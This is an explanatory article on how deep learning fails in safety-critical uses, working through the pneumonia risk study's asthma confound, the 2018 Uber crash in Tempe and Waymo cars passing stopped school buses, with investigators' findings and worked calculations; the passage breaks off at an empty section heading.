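# Contextual and causal reasoning failures of deep learning in safety-critical applications

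## How deep learning reaches a decision, and what safety engineering expects of it

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples. Developers collect inputs with known answers, such as street photographs with the pedestrians marked or medical records that show whether each patient survived, and adjust a large mathematical function until its outputs come close to those answers. The function is a deep neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculations. Its adjustable numbers, called weights, come from the data rather than from a programmer. Safety-critical systems, whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage, now use these networks to detect obstacles for automated cars, read medical scans and support the control of aircraft.

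Safety engineers developed their methods for machines where someone can write down what each component must do and then show that the component does it. Nobody writes such a description for a neural network, and much of the trouble with deep learning in cars, hospitals and aircraft comes from this.

### Training a network

A network that estimates a pneumonia patient's risk of death, for example, takes the patient's record as its input x and outputs a number p between 0 and 1. The known answer y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. The weights start at random values, so the first outputs are useless as estimates of risk.

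A loss function turns each error into a penalty. With the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, the penalty for a patient who died is −ln p. That comes to 2.3 if the network gave the patient a 10 per cent risk, and to 0.1 if it gave 90 per cent. For a survivor the penalty is −ln(1 − p). An algorithm then works out how the average penalty L would change with each weight w, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

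w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Training repeats this step many thousands of times. The step size η, called the learning rate, is a hyperparameter, which is a setting that the developer chooses before training. The number of layers is another. Theory gives only rough guidance on these choices, so developers try several settings, score each network on examples held out of training, and keep the one that scores best.

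The form of the penalty determines what the network learns to output. Suppose 200 patients have identical records and 15 of them died. The output with the lowest average penalty for that group is the observed frequency, 15/200, or 7.5 per cent. Real records are never identical, so the network has to interpolate between similar ones, but the target is still the conditional probability P(y | x), the chance of outcome y among cases where one observes x. The penalty does not depend on why the 15 patients died. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) describes networks of this kind as capturing statistical dependencies between inputs and outputs with high accuracy, but not a concise set of underlying principles.

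Low error on the training data is also weak evidence of low error on new data. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that even a network with zero loss in training is not guaranteed zero loss after deployment. Statistical bounds on the error exist, but they rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

### Seeing and doing

A hospital that uses a risk estimate to decide who gets a bed needs to know what will happen to the patient if the staff act in a certain way. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when somebody sets x to a value rather than observing it. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, illustrates the difference with a shop that can predict floss sales from records showing that customers who buy toothpaste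 are more likely to buy floss. The shop can't tell from those records what would happen if it doubled a price, because earlier price rises took place under other market conditions and customers may react differently this time.

The two probabilities can differ when there is a confounder, a factor that influences both an input and the outcome, so that the two are correlated even if neither causes the other. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on hospital data that correctly predicts that patients in intensive care are more likely to die. This does not imply that closing the unit would save lives, because severe illness both puts people in intensive care and kills them.

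A randomised trial removes the problem, since chance decides who gets the treatment and chance has no link to severity. Without a trial one needs an assumption about causes. If Z is the only factor that affects both X and Y, then

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z), summed over the values z of Z.

The formula takes the outcome for each value of Z and averages these outcomes, weighting each by how common that value is in the whole population. Data can supply every term on the right-hand side but cannot confirm that Z is the only confounder. Pearl points out that in this simplest case, the assumption has no testable consequences.

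Pearl concluded that observation alone cannot answer questions about action, "regardless of how big the data". *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still uses his classification, and places supervised learning, which is training on labelled examples, at the level of observation. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) disputes the framing, arguing that ordinary probability theory can express causal questions without a special notation. The dispute probably changes little for a hospital, because in either notation somebody has to put into the model how treatment affects death, and a network trained only to match past records does not contain that information.

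### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s a project at several institutions compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home, which is cheaper and also safer for them. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the project, which Rich Caruana had worked on. One of the project's datasets covered 14,199 patients, 10.86 per cent of whom died, with 46 features for each patient, from age to chest X-ray findings.

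Neural networks were the most accurate method as measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On one dataset the network reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted features. On the 14,199 patients, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. A less accurate method in the comparison had produced readable if-then rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with a history of asthma. The pattern was real because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than average. Another reason, which Caruana (2017) gave in a talk, is that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Using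 the rule to decide who could safely stay at home would still have been dangerous.

To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose that a hospital has 1,000 pneumonia patients, 200 of whom have asthma, and that whether a patient gets intensive care depends only on asthma and chance.

| Invented data | Intensive care | No intensive care | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 9 of 180 died (5%) | 6 of 20 died (30%) | 15 of 200 died (7.5%) |
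| No asthma | 4 of 80 died (5%) | 72 of 720 died (10%) | 76 of 800 died (9.5%) |
| Everyone | 13 of 260 died (5%) | 78 of 740 died (10.5%) | 91 of 1,000 died (9.1%) |

A network whose inputs include asthma but not treatment will predict a 7.5 per cent risk of death for asthmatics and 9.5 per cent for other patients. Both figures are correct, and a test on new patients from the same hospital would confirm them. If the hospital then uses these predictions to send its lowest-risk patients home, the asthmatics will go first. Without intensive care, 30 per cent of them will die, raising the number of deaths among asthmatics from 15 to 60.

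Asthma also confounds the relationship between treatment and death in this table. The death rate among patients without intensive care, P(death | no intensive care), was 10.5%. This is lower than the death rate if the unit closed, P(death | do(no intensive care)), because asthmatics, who need the unit most, are only 20 of those 740 patients but 20% of all patients. Weighting the two groups by their share of all patients, as the formula above requires, gives a death rate after closure of 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%.

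The project could have repaired the network's asthma error, for example by retraining it without the asthma feature, but rejected the network because nobody could tell what other errors it had learned. Caruana and colleagues suggest that pregnant women might also have received aggressive care, in which case the network might have recommended keeping them out of hospital. Logistic regression learned the asthma error too, but as a single weight, which the researchers could set to zero or change from negative to positive.

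Their caution looks justified in hindsight. For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the same patients. It adds up one curve per feature and some terms for pairs of features. In this model, a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease each lowered the predicted risk as well, probably again because such patients get earlier and more aggressive care. The original study had recognised neither pattern. According to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's group believes that the 1990s network had learned the chest-pain pattern without anyone noticing.

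The readable model scored 0.857, slightly above logistic regression at 0.843 and above two less readable methods, so readability did not lower the score on these data. This is encouraging for hospital records with 46 named features. It is much weaker evidence about camera images, where the inputs are pixels and no single pixel has a meaning that a doctor or engineer could check.

### Three failures in one example

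None of the 46 features recorded the treatment a patient later received. Treatment was missing context, meaning a fact about the situation, beyond the immediate input, that changes the right output. More patient records with the same features would not have supplied it. Whether this context matters depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) remarked in a talk that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, who presumably wants to know how patients fare under the usual care. The model needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose that care.

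The asthma rule also illustrates two separate faults, reliance on correlations and decisions that nobody can trace. Logistic regression had only the first. Caruana and colleagues warn that their own readable model is still correlational, and that its curves would change if one added or removed features. It contains jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86 whose causes they can only guess at; the first may reflect retirement and a change of insurance. Readability helps when an expert recognises a pattern as wrong, which was easy in the case of asthma.

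Engineers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the answer in the training data without causing it, and stops predicting it when conditions change. The National Academies committee cites a system that used snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. A history of asthma was a similar shortcut because it stood in for intensive care.

Checking a model's accuracy after deployment does not always reveal that it is causing harm. In the invented hospital it would, because the deaths of asthmatics at home would contradict the low predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case where it would not. A medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients, so it reserves the treatment for those with the longest predicted survival. These patients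 have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The patients who would have benefited now go untreated and die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUC stays as high as before or rises. The paper's proof covers a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, some harmful policies still raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

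The pneumonia study shows only a slight dependence on tuning. The 2015 model uses 10 of 1,035 possible pairs of features, a number chosen by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data, scoring on the rest, rotating the parts, and keeping the setting that scores best. Cross-validation is a sensible way to raise a score, but it could not have removed the asthma pattern, because that pattern raises the score too.

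Large networks involve many more such choices. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, engineers at the car supplier Bosch, include the selection of training data, the weighting of the loss and the network's architecture. Any of these choices can have harmful side effects that tests do not uncover, and the engineers want developers to justify each one with evidence. They also discuss underspecification, in which one training procedure yields many models that have equal test scores but behave differently in use. A developer who keeps scoring candidate models on the same test set also lets information about that set leak into the design, which makes the score less reliable.

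### What safety engineers ask for

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and they consider a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. The National Academies committee describes the usual process. Engineers first carry out a hazard analysis to identify what could go wrong, with its causes and consequences. They rate the likelihood and severity of each hazard, decide on safeguards, and write safety requirements for the system and its software. After building the system, they gather evidence that it meets its specification (verification) and that it is fit for its purpose (validation). Monitoring and maintenance follow, as does certification under a formal standard in some industries.

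The evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For an automated vehicle, the stated use includes an operational design domain, which is the range of roads, weather and speeds in which its designers intend it to work. This approach has a strong record in aviation. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, and the committee estimated that at this rate a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

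A hazard analysis of the pneumonia project would have listed the hazard "a patient who needs intensive care is sent home because of a low risk score". A requirement might then have been that a history of asthma must never lower a patient's risk score. An engineer can check this in a logistic regression model by reading the coefficient for asthma, but can only run tests on the network, and those tests may miss cases that matter.

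The committee calls the distance between the two fields a "safety gap" and quantifies it. The best image classifier it cites labels 97.0 per cent of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of one in a billion (10⁻⁹). The classifier's error rate is 30 million times higher. The comparison is loose, since one rate is for mislabelled photographs and the other is for failures of engineered systems, and the committee's knowledge ends with 2024. Better classifiers would not change the conclusion much, because even at 99.9 per cent accuracy the error rate would be a million times the baseline.

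An average also does not show where the errors fall. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), committee member Thomas Dietterich says that machine learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while people who build safety-critical systems worry about the worst case. Training lowers the average penalty, and it tends to do so by accepting more errors on rare cases, such as a wheelchair user on a dark road, in exchange for fewer on common ones.

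Specification is arguably the harder problem. A conventional component has a written description of its function, but the committee observes that a learned component is specified by its training examples, which are always incomplete. Abrecht and colleagues also see an advantage here, because networks are useful precisely for tasks that nobody can specify in detail, such as recognising a pedestrian from pixels. The committee therefore does not expect better learning alone to close the gap in specification. It wants engineers to design the whole system around a component that will make mistakes. For example, radar and lidar can back up the camera, and the car can slow down when its uncertainty is high. By at least one account, progress has been slow. In March 2026 the New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, judged that the difficulty of integrating machine learning into safety-critical applications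 still sharply limits its productive impact.

Engineers can produce evidence about a network in several ways. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set, but the National Academies committee found that the available techniques can only handle networks orders of magnitude smaller than current perception networks. A runtime monitor is a component that checks a system in use and warns or intervenes when the system's output is not trustworthy. A common reason for a warning is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Many monitors are also learned components and make errors too.

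Traceability has two meanings in this context. Development traceability means recording links from each safety requirement to the data, model and tests meant to satisfy it. Decision traceability means being able to reconstruct why a system produced a particular output. Even if the pneumonia researchers had documented every patient record, setting and test behind their neural network, they would not have known why it rated a given patient as low risk.

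## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had developed the system and was testing it on public roads with one employee behind the wheel as operator. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and the car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

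The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Decisions were much easier to trace here than in the pneumonia study because the software had logged its intermediate results, including how it classified the woman and where it predicted she would go. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber gave investigators a summary of these data and a playback of the sensor readings, which they used to build a timeline. A model that turns camera images directly into steering commands might have left no such records.

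### The last 5.6 seconds

The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. When these detected an object, the software tracked it, estimated its speed and direction, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from a goal and a tracking history. The goal was the typical behaviour of that class of object in that place, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in traffic. The tracking history listed the positions where the software had already located the object. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed its plan.

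The table below follows the NTSB's timeline. The agency gives the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds, and the others are estimates based on the car's recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance | Class | Predicted path | Tracking history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection |
| 5.2 | 100 m | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None, treated as a new object |
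| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary | Lost |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the left lane | Used |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | Several switches between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane | Lost at each switch |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary | Lost |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Used |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Lost |
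| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead | Lost |

The car was in the right-hand lane, so it had no reason to brake for an object travelling along the left lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the woman. By 1.2 seconds she was too far into the car's lane for that, and the software registered an emergency for the first time. It then held off braking for one second. At 0.2 seconds it sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

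The woman was crossing from left to right throughout. Given the lane widths, she must have covered at least 7 metres between the first detection and the impact, at an average of more than a metre per second. Two of her positions, half a second apart, would have been enough to show that she was moving towards the car's lane.

### Rules that discarded context

The car's sensors in Tempe had measured the relevant context, but Uber's design rules kept it out of the prediction, whereas in the pneumonia study the missing context was the treatment, which the records did not contain.

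Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. A single position does not show direction, so the prediction then depended only on the object's goal. Objects in the class "other" had no goal. The software treated them as stationary and did not count them as possible obstacles unless they were already directly in the car's path. For part of the approach, it therefore treated a woman walking towards the car's lane as a stationary object next to the lane.

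The software could assign a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of travelling along that lane, but it assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross, based on their observed speed and direction, but only while it classified them as a pedestrian. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) from the crash site.

Loss of history, the best-known part of this case, doesn't fully explain the failure. According to the timeline, the software classified the woman as a bicycle from 2.6 until 1.5 seconds before impact. It used her history during that period, in which she moved at least a metre sideways, but still predicted that she would travel straight up the left lane. The NTSB does not explain how the software weighed history against goals, but the goal seems to have outweighed the history. Keeping the history might not have been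 enough unless the software also allowed for someone with a bicycle crossing the road.

Uber knew that people crossed there. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians. The company trained operators for this on a closed course with motorised dummies. A hazard analysis like the one described in the previous section should have turned this known hazard into a software requirement. The NTSB found that Uber had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Uber's stated operating conditions for Tempe excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but not roads where people cross between junctions.

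### Could the car have stopped?

The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², about 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity (g). The car was travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph). At constant deceleration, the stopping distance is

d = v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 m

Uber had also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, to 5 m/s³. At that rate the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². In that time the car travels 20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³/6 ≈ 26 m and slows to 15.1 m/s. Stopping from there takes another 15.1²/(2 × 7) ≈ 16 m, for a total of about 42 m.

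When the woman had just entered the left through lane, 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact. A correct prediction then would have left 32 metres more than the car needed to stop. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, that margin was down to 8 metres. A correct prediction at that moment would have been just early enough for a full stop, provided the computer and brakes responded within 0.4 seconds. The stop would not have required emergency braking or any action by the operator. A slightly later response might also have saved her, since a slowing car would have given her more time to leave the lane.

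At 1.2 seconds before impact, only 22 metres remained, and the software could no longer stop the car within its braking limits. The car could brake harder than those limits allowed. Tempe police measured an average deceleration of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop the car in about 21 metres if the brakes reached full force instantly. Real brakes take time to reach full force, so a collision was probably unavoidable by then, but braking could still have reduced the impact speed below 39 mph.

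Two more of Uber's rules prevented the car from braking hard at that point. The first was action suppression, a one-second pause after the software detected an emergency, during which it could check the hazard and the operator could take over. Uber introduced the pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The second rule prohibited maximum braking if it would soften a collision but not prevent it.

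The software's rules for emergencies nearly ruled out automatic emergency braking. The software defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required more than 7 m/s² of deceleration or more than 5 m/s³ of jerk. It then let the car continue for one second and braked hard only if the car could now avoid the collision within those limits. A car that can't stop in time from 22 metres away generally can't do so after driving most of that distance, so hard braking could follow only if the hazard had eased, for example because a pedestrian had moved out of the way.

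Removing the pause alone would not have helped much. Under the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

### Which parts were learned

The NTSB refers to machine learning only in general terms and doesn't say how Uber built the classifier. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024), a University of York analysis of responsibility for AI systems, states that machine-learning components both classified objects and predicted their paths. Its main sources were the NTSB's report, a report by Uber and a published study of the accident's organisational causes.

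The classifier very plausibly used deep learning, since developers usually turn to it for recognising objects from sensor data. It is less clear whether path prediction did. In *Uncertainty-aware Short-term Motion Prediction of Traffic Actors for Autonomous Driving* (2018), Djuric, Radosavljevic and colleagues at Uber's own group wrote that most deployed systems still predicted motion with hand-engineered methods, some of which matched each vehicle to a lane on the map and projected it forward. They objected that such methods often impose unrealistic assumptions, such as that traffic always follows lanes. They trained a network on 240 hours of driving to predict vehicles' paths over three seconds and tested it on self-driving cars, but they did not describe the software in the Tempe car.

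The NTSB's account of goals and discarded histories suggests that engineers wrote these rules, though a learned component may have worked within them. Deep learning was therefore probably a source of the unstable classifications, but probably not of the decisions to reset the history, ignore jaywalking and delay the brakes. A learned predictor might not have solved the problem. The network of Djuric and colleagues takes its inputs from a tracking system that they assume already works, so if the tracker forgot an object's past, the network would lack that information too.

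Why the classifier failed remains unknown. The NTSB attributes the failure to the absence of a crosswalk in one passage, while in another it writes that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not assign them the goal of crossing. Another plausible reason is that the training data had too few examples of people pushing bicycles at night, though the agency presents no evidence for this. Investigators can trace the decision through the logs only as far as the label "vehicle" or "bicycle".

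### The operator and the disabled brakes

Uber relied on the operator to catch the software's errors, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. A camera in the car recorded her looking down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance down began about 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds. The software gave no alert when action suppression began, so its only warning came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

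The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time. This estimate seems low. The agency appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time it would have taken to reach her at full speed, but a braking car covers only about half as much ground in that time as a car that keeps its speed.

Her inattention was also a foreseeable result of the job. Research across several industries shows that people monitor automation poorly, especially when it seldom fails, which psychologists call automation complacency. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber's cameras could have shown operators using phones, but supervisors rarely reviewed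 the recordings, even though the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018.

The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber's installation switched them off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber gave two technical reasons: the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands.

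Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system switched on, varying the woman's walking speed and angle. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact and avoided her in 17 of 20 variations. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. However, the British testing organisation Thatcham Research repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber had removed a backup that could probably have prevented the death or made the collision much less severe, and had not given its own system equivalent abilities.

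### Findings and changes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

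The agency does not assign legal blame. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Ryan and colleagues warn that human operators can become a "liability sink", taking the blame for the outputs of a system they did not create and may not understand. The term only partly fits this case, because the operator broke an explicit ban on phones. But she was the last safeguard left after Uber had removed or weakened several others.

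The NTSB made six recommendations, none of them directly about the software. It asked NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to require safety self-assessments from companies that test automated vehicles and to evaluate those assessments. Submission was voluntary, and only 16 companies had submitted one, although 62 had permits to test in California alone. The NTSB asked Arizona to require an application from each developer, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review it before the state grants a permit. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same, and Uber to complete a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks.

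Uber changed the software before it resumed testing in December 2018. The software now kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and it could assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians anywhere. Uber removed action suppression and allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. It also raised the jerk limit, so a car travelling at 20 m/s can stop in a shorter distance, about 32 metres. The company moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. Two people again rode in each car, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

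At the investigators' request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of the software from September 2018. According to the company, this version classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. This is good evidence that the changes address this crash, but weak evidence about other situations, since Uber's engineers knew the case when they made the changes. The company also reported that removing action suppression had not led to more false alarms. It was then testing at no more than 25 mph, where a car under the new limits needs only about 11 metres to stop and the software has more time to confirm a hazard before it must brake. It is uncertain whether the result would hold at 45 mph.

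Uber published its own safety report in November 2018, saying it was working on a safety case. A critique on the blog Safe Autonomy, *uber atg safety report* (2018), welcomed the plan but found nothing resembling a formal safety case in the documents. It also objected that Uber's development process emphasised fixing bugs found in testing, which the reviewer did not consider sufficient for life-critical software in any field. The safety case was still in development in June 2019, when Kenner (2019), Uber's director of product safety engineering, presented the company's approach at the *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*. The open challenges he listed included uncertainty in perception and the difficulty of writing requirements for AI.

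## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

Waymo, an Alphabet company, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. During the 2025–26 school year, its cars repeatedly broke the law by driving past school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. Waymo changed its software in November 2025 to prevent this, but more violations followed. No known injuries resulted.

Outsiders could partly check whether Waymo's repair worked, because its cars stayed on the road and cameras on the school buses kept recording them. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, Uber's main evidence for its repairs was a replay of that one crash.

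### What a stopped school bus requires

Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped when they approach a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Stop arms are stop signs that fold out from the side of the bus. The rule also applies to oncoming traffic, with limited exceptions for physically divided highways, according to the law firm Reyes Law.

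The same bus in the same lane can therefore require different behaviour. Other drivers may pass a school bus like any other large vehicle when its lights are off, but they have to wait when its lights are on, unless perhaps they are on the far side of a median. At a stop sign on a pole, drivers stop and then go when the way is clear, but at a stop sign on a bus, they have to stay until the sign folds away. The safety engineer Phil Koopman uses this example in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin school district, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that Waymo's cars treat a school bus like an ordinary stop sign, and that some do not stop at all.

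The rule applies even when the road looks empty because it also protects children who are not yet visible. Children were visible in only seven of 22 Austin videos, according to local reporting cited by The Independent. In the other 15, a child could still have stepped out from in front of the bus.

### From the Atlanta video to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove off along its left side. It passed the extended stop arm and went near children who were getting off. A local television station broadcast a video of the manoeuvre.

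On 17 October, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles. The agency knew of only this one incident but thought earlier ones were likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

The Atlanta case prompted the Austin school district to review footage from its 519 buses, all of which have cameras. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, a district police official said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The cameras had recorded 19 violations by mid-November. Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

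Waymo explained the failures in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA on 10 December. Its software has features that keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

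Moving out of a bus's way is usually correct, but not while its stop arm is out. The cars had already slowed or stopped for the bus, so the software had presumably detected the relevant facts before another rule overrode that response.

The filing does not say why testing before the release missed the effect, or whether a neural network makes these predictions, so the role of learned components in the violations is not public. Koopman writes that he would expect a system that uses end-to-end machine learning, meaning a network trained to go from sensor data to driving decisions, to have difficulty with rare situations that have their own driving rules. He does not claim that this caused the violations.

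Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025, a month before the faulty release. Koopman observes that if the failures were new, those miles were driven by different software and did not predict how the new version would behave around school buses.

On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it installed the fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The updated vehicles no longer prioritised avoiding obstruction over waiting for a school bus with its signals on. The December recall, number 25E-084, formalised this fix and required no further work on the cars.

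Waymo wrote to the Austin school district on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five of the 19 violations had happened since that letter. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo refused the lawyers' demand that it keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

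These five violations are weaker evidence against the fix than the letter makes them seem. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the 19 recordings end on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing it, so the cars involved may still have had the old software.

Waymo's filing links only 12 citations to the fault it describes, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations either had another cause or were cases that Waymo had not connected to that fault.

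### The remote assistant's answer on 12 January 2026

Waymo's cars can contact remote assistance, where a person gives them information or advice. One such exchange preceded a violation in Austin on 12 January 2026, nearly two months after the fix. The NTSB has published a preliminary account of the incident.

At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A Waymo car without passengers, travelling east in the left through lane, was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.

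The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the right eastbound lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

School Bus Fleet's headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is overstated, because the NTSB has not determined a cause. The agent's answer was wrong, but the design of the exchange deserves as much attention. The prompt combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The NTSB's account mentions no second check on the answer, although the car had already stopped for the bus. The agency has not published what the agent could see. Strobing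 lights are dark part of the time, so they could have looked off in a still image or a very short clip.

Passing a school bus whose signals are on can kill a child, while waiting for one whose signals are off wastes perhaps a minute, so a safer design would require more evidence for driving on than for staying put. For example, the software could keep the car where it is if the agent's answer conflicts with the car's own detection of the lights and stop arms.

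This violation does not fit the fault in the recall report, where the software decided to clear the way. On East Oltorf Street the car waited until a remote agent gave it the wrong information, so even a perfect repair of the recalled fault might not have prevented the violation. Remote assistance can supply missing context only if the software recognises that it needs help and the agent sees the scene correctly, and here the agent did not. A month earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what criteria the software and the remote agents use to decide whether a car may pass a stopped bus.

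### Violations after the fix

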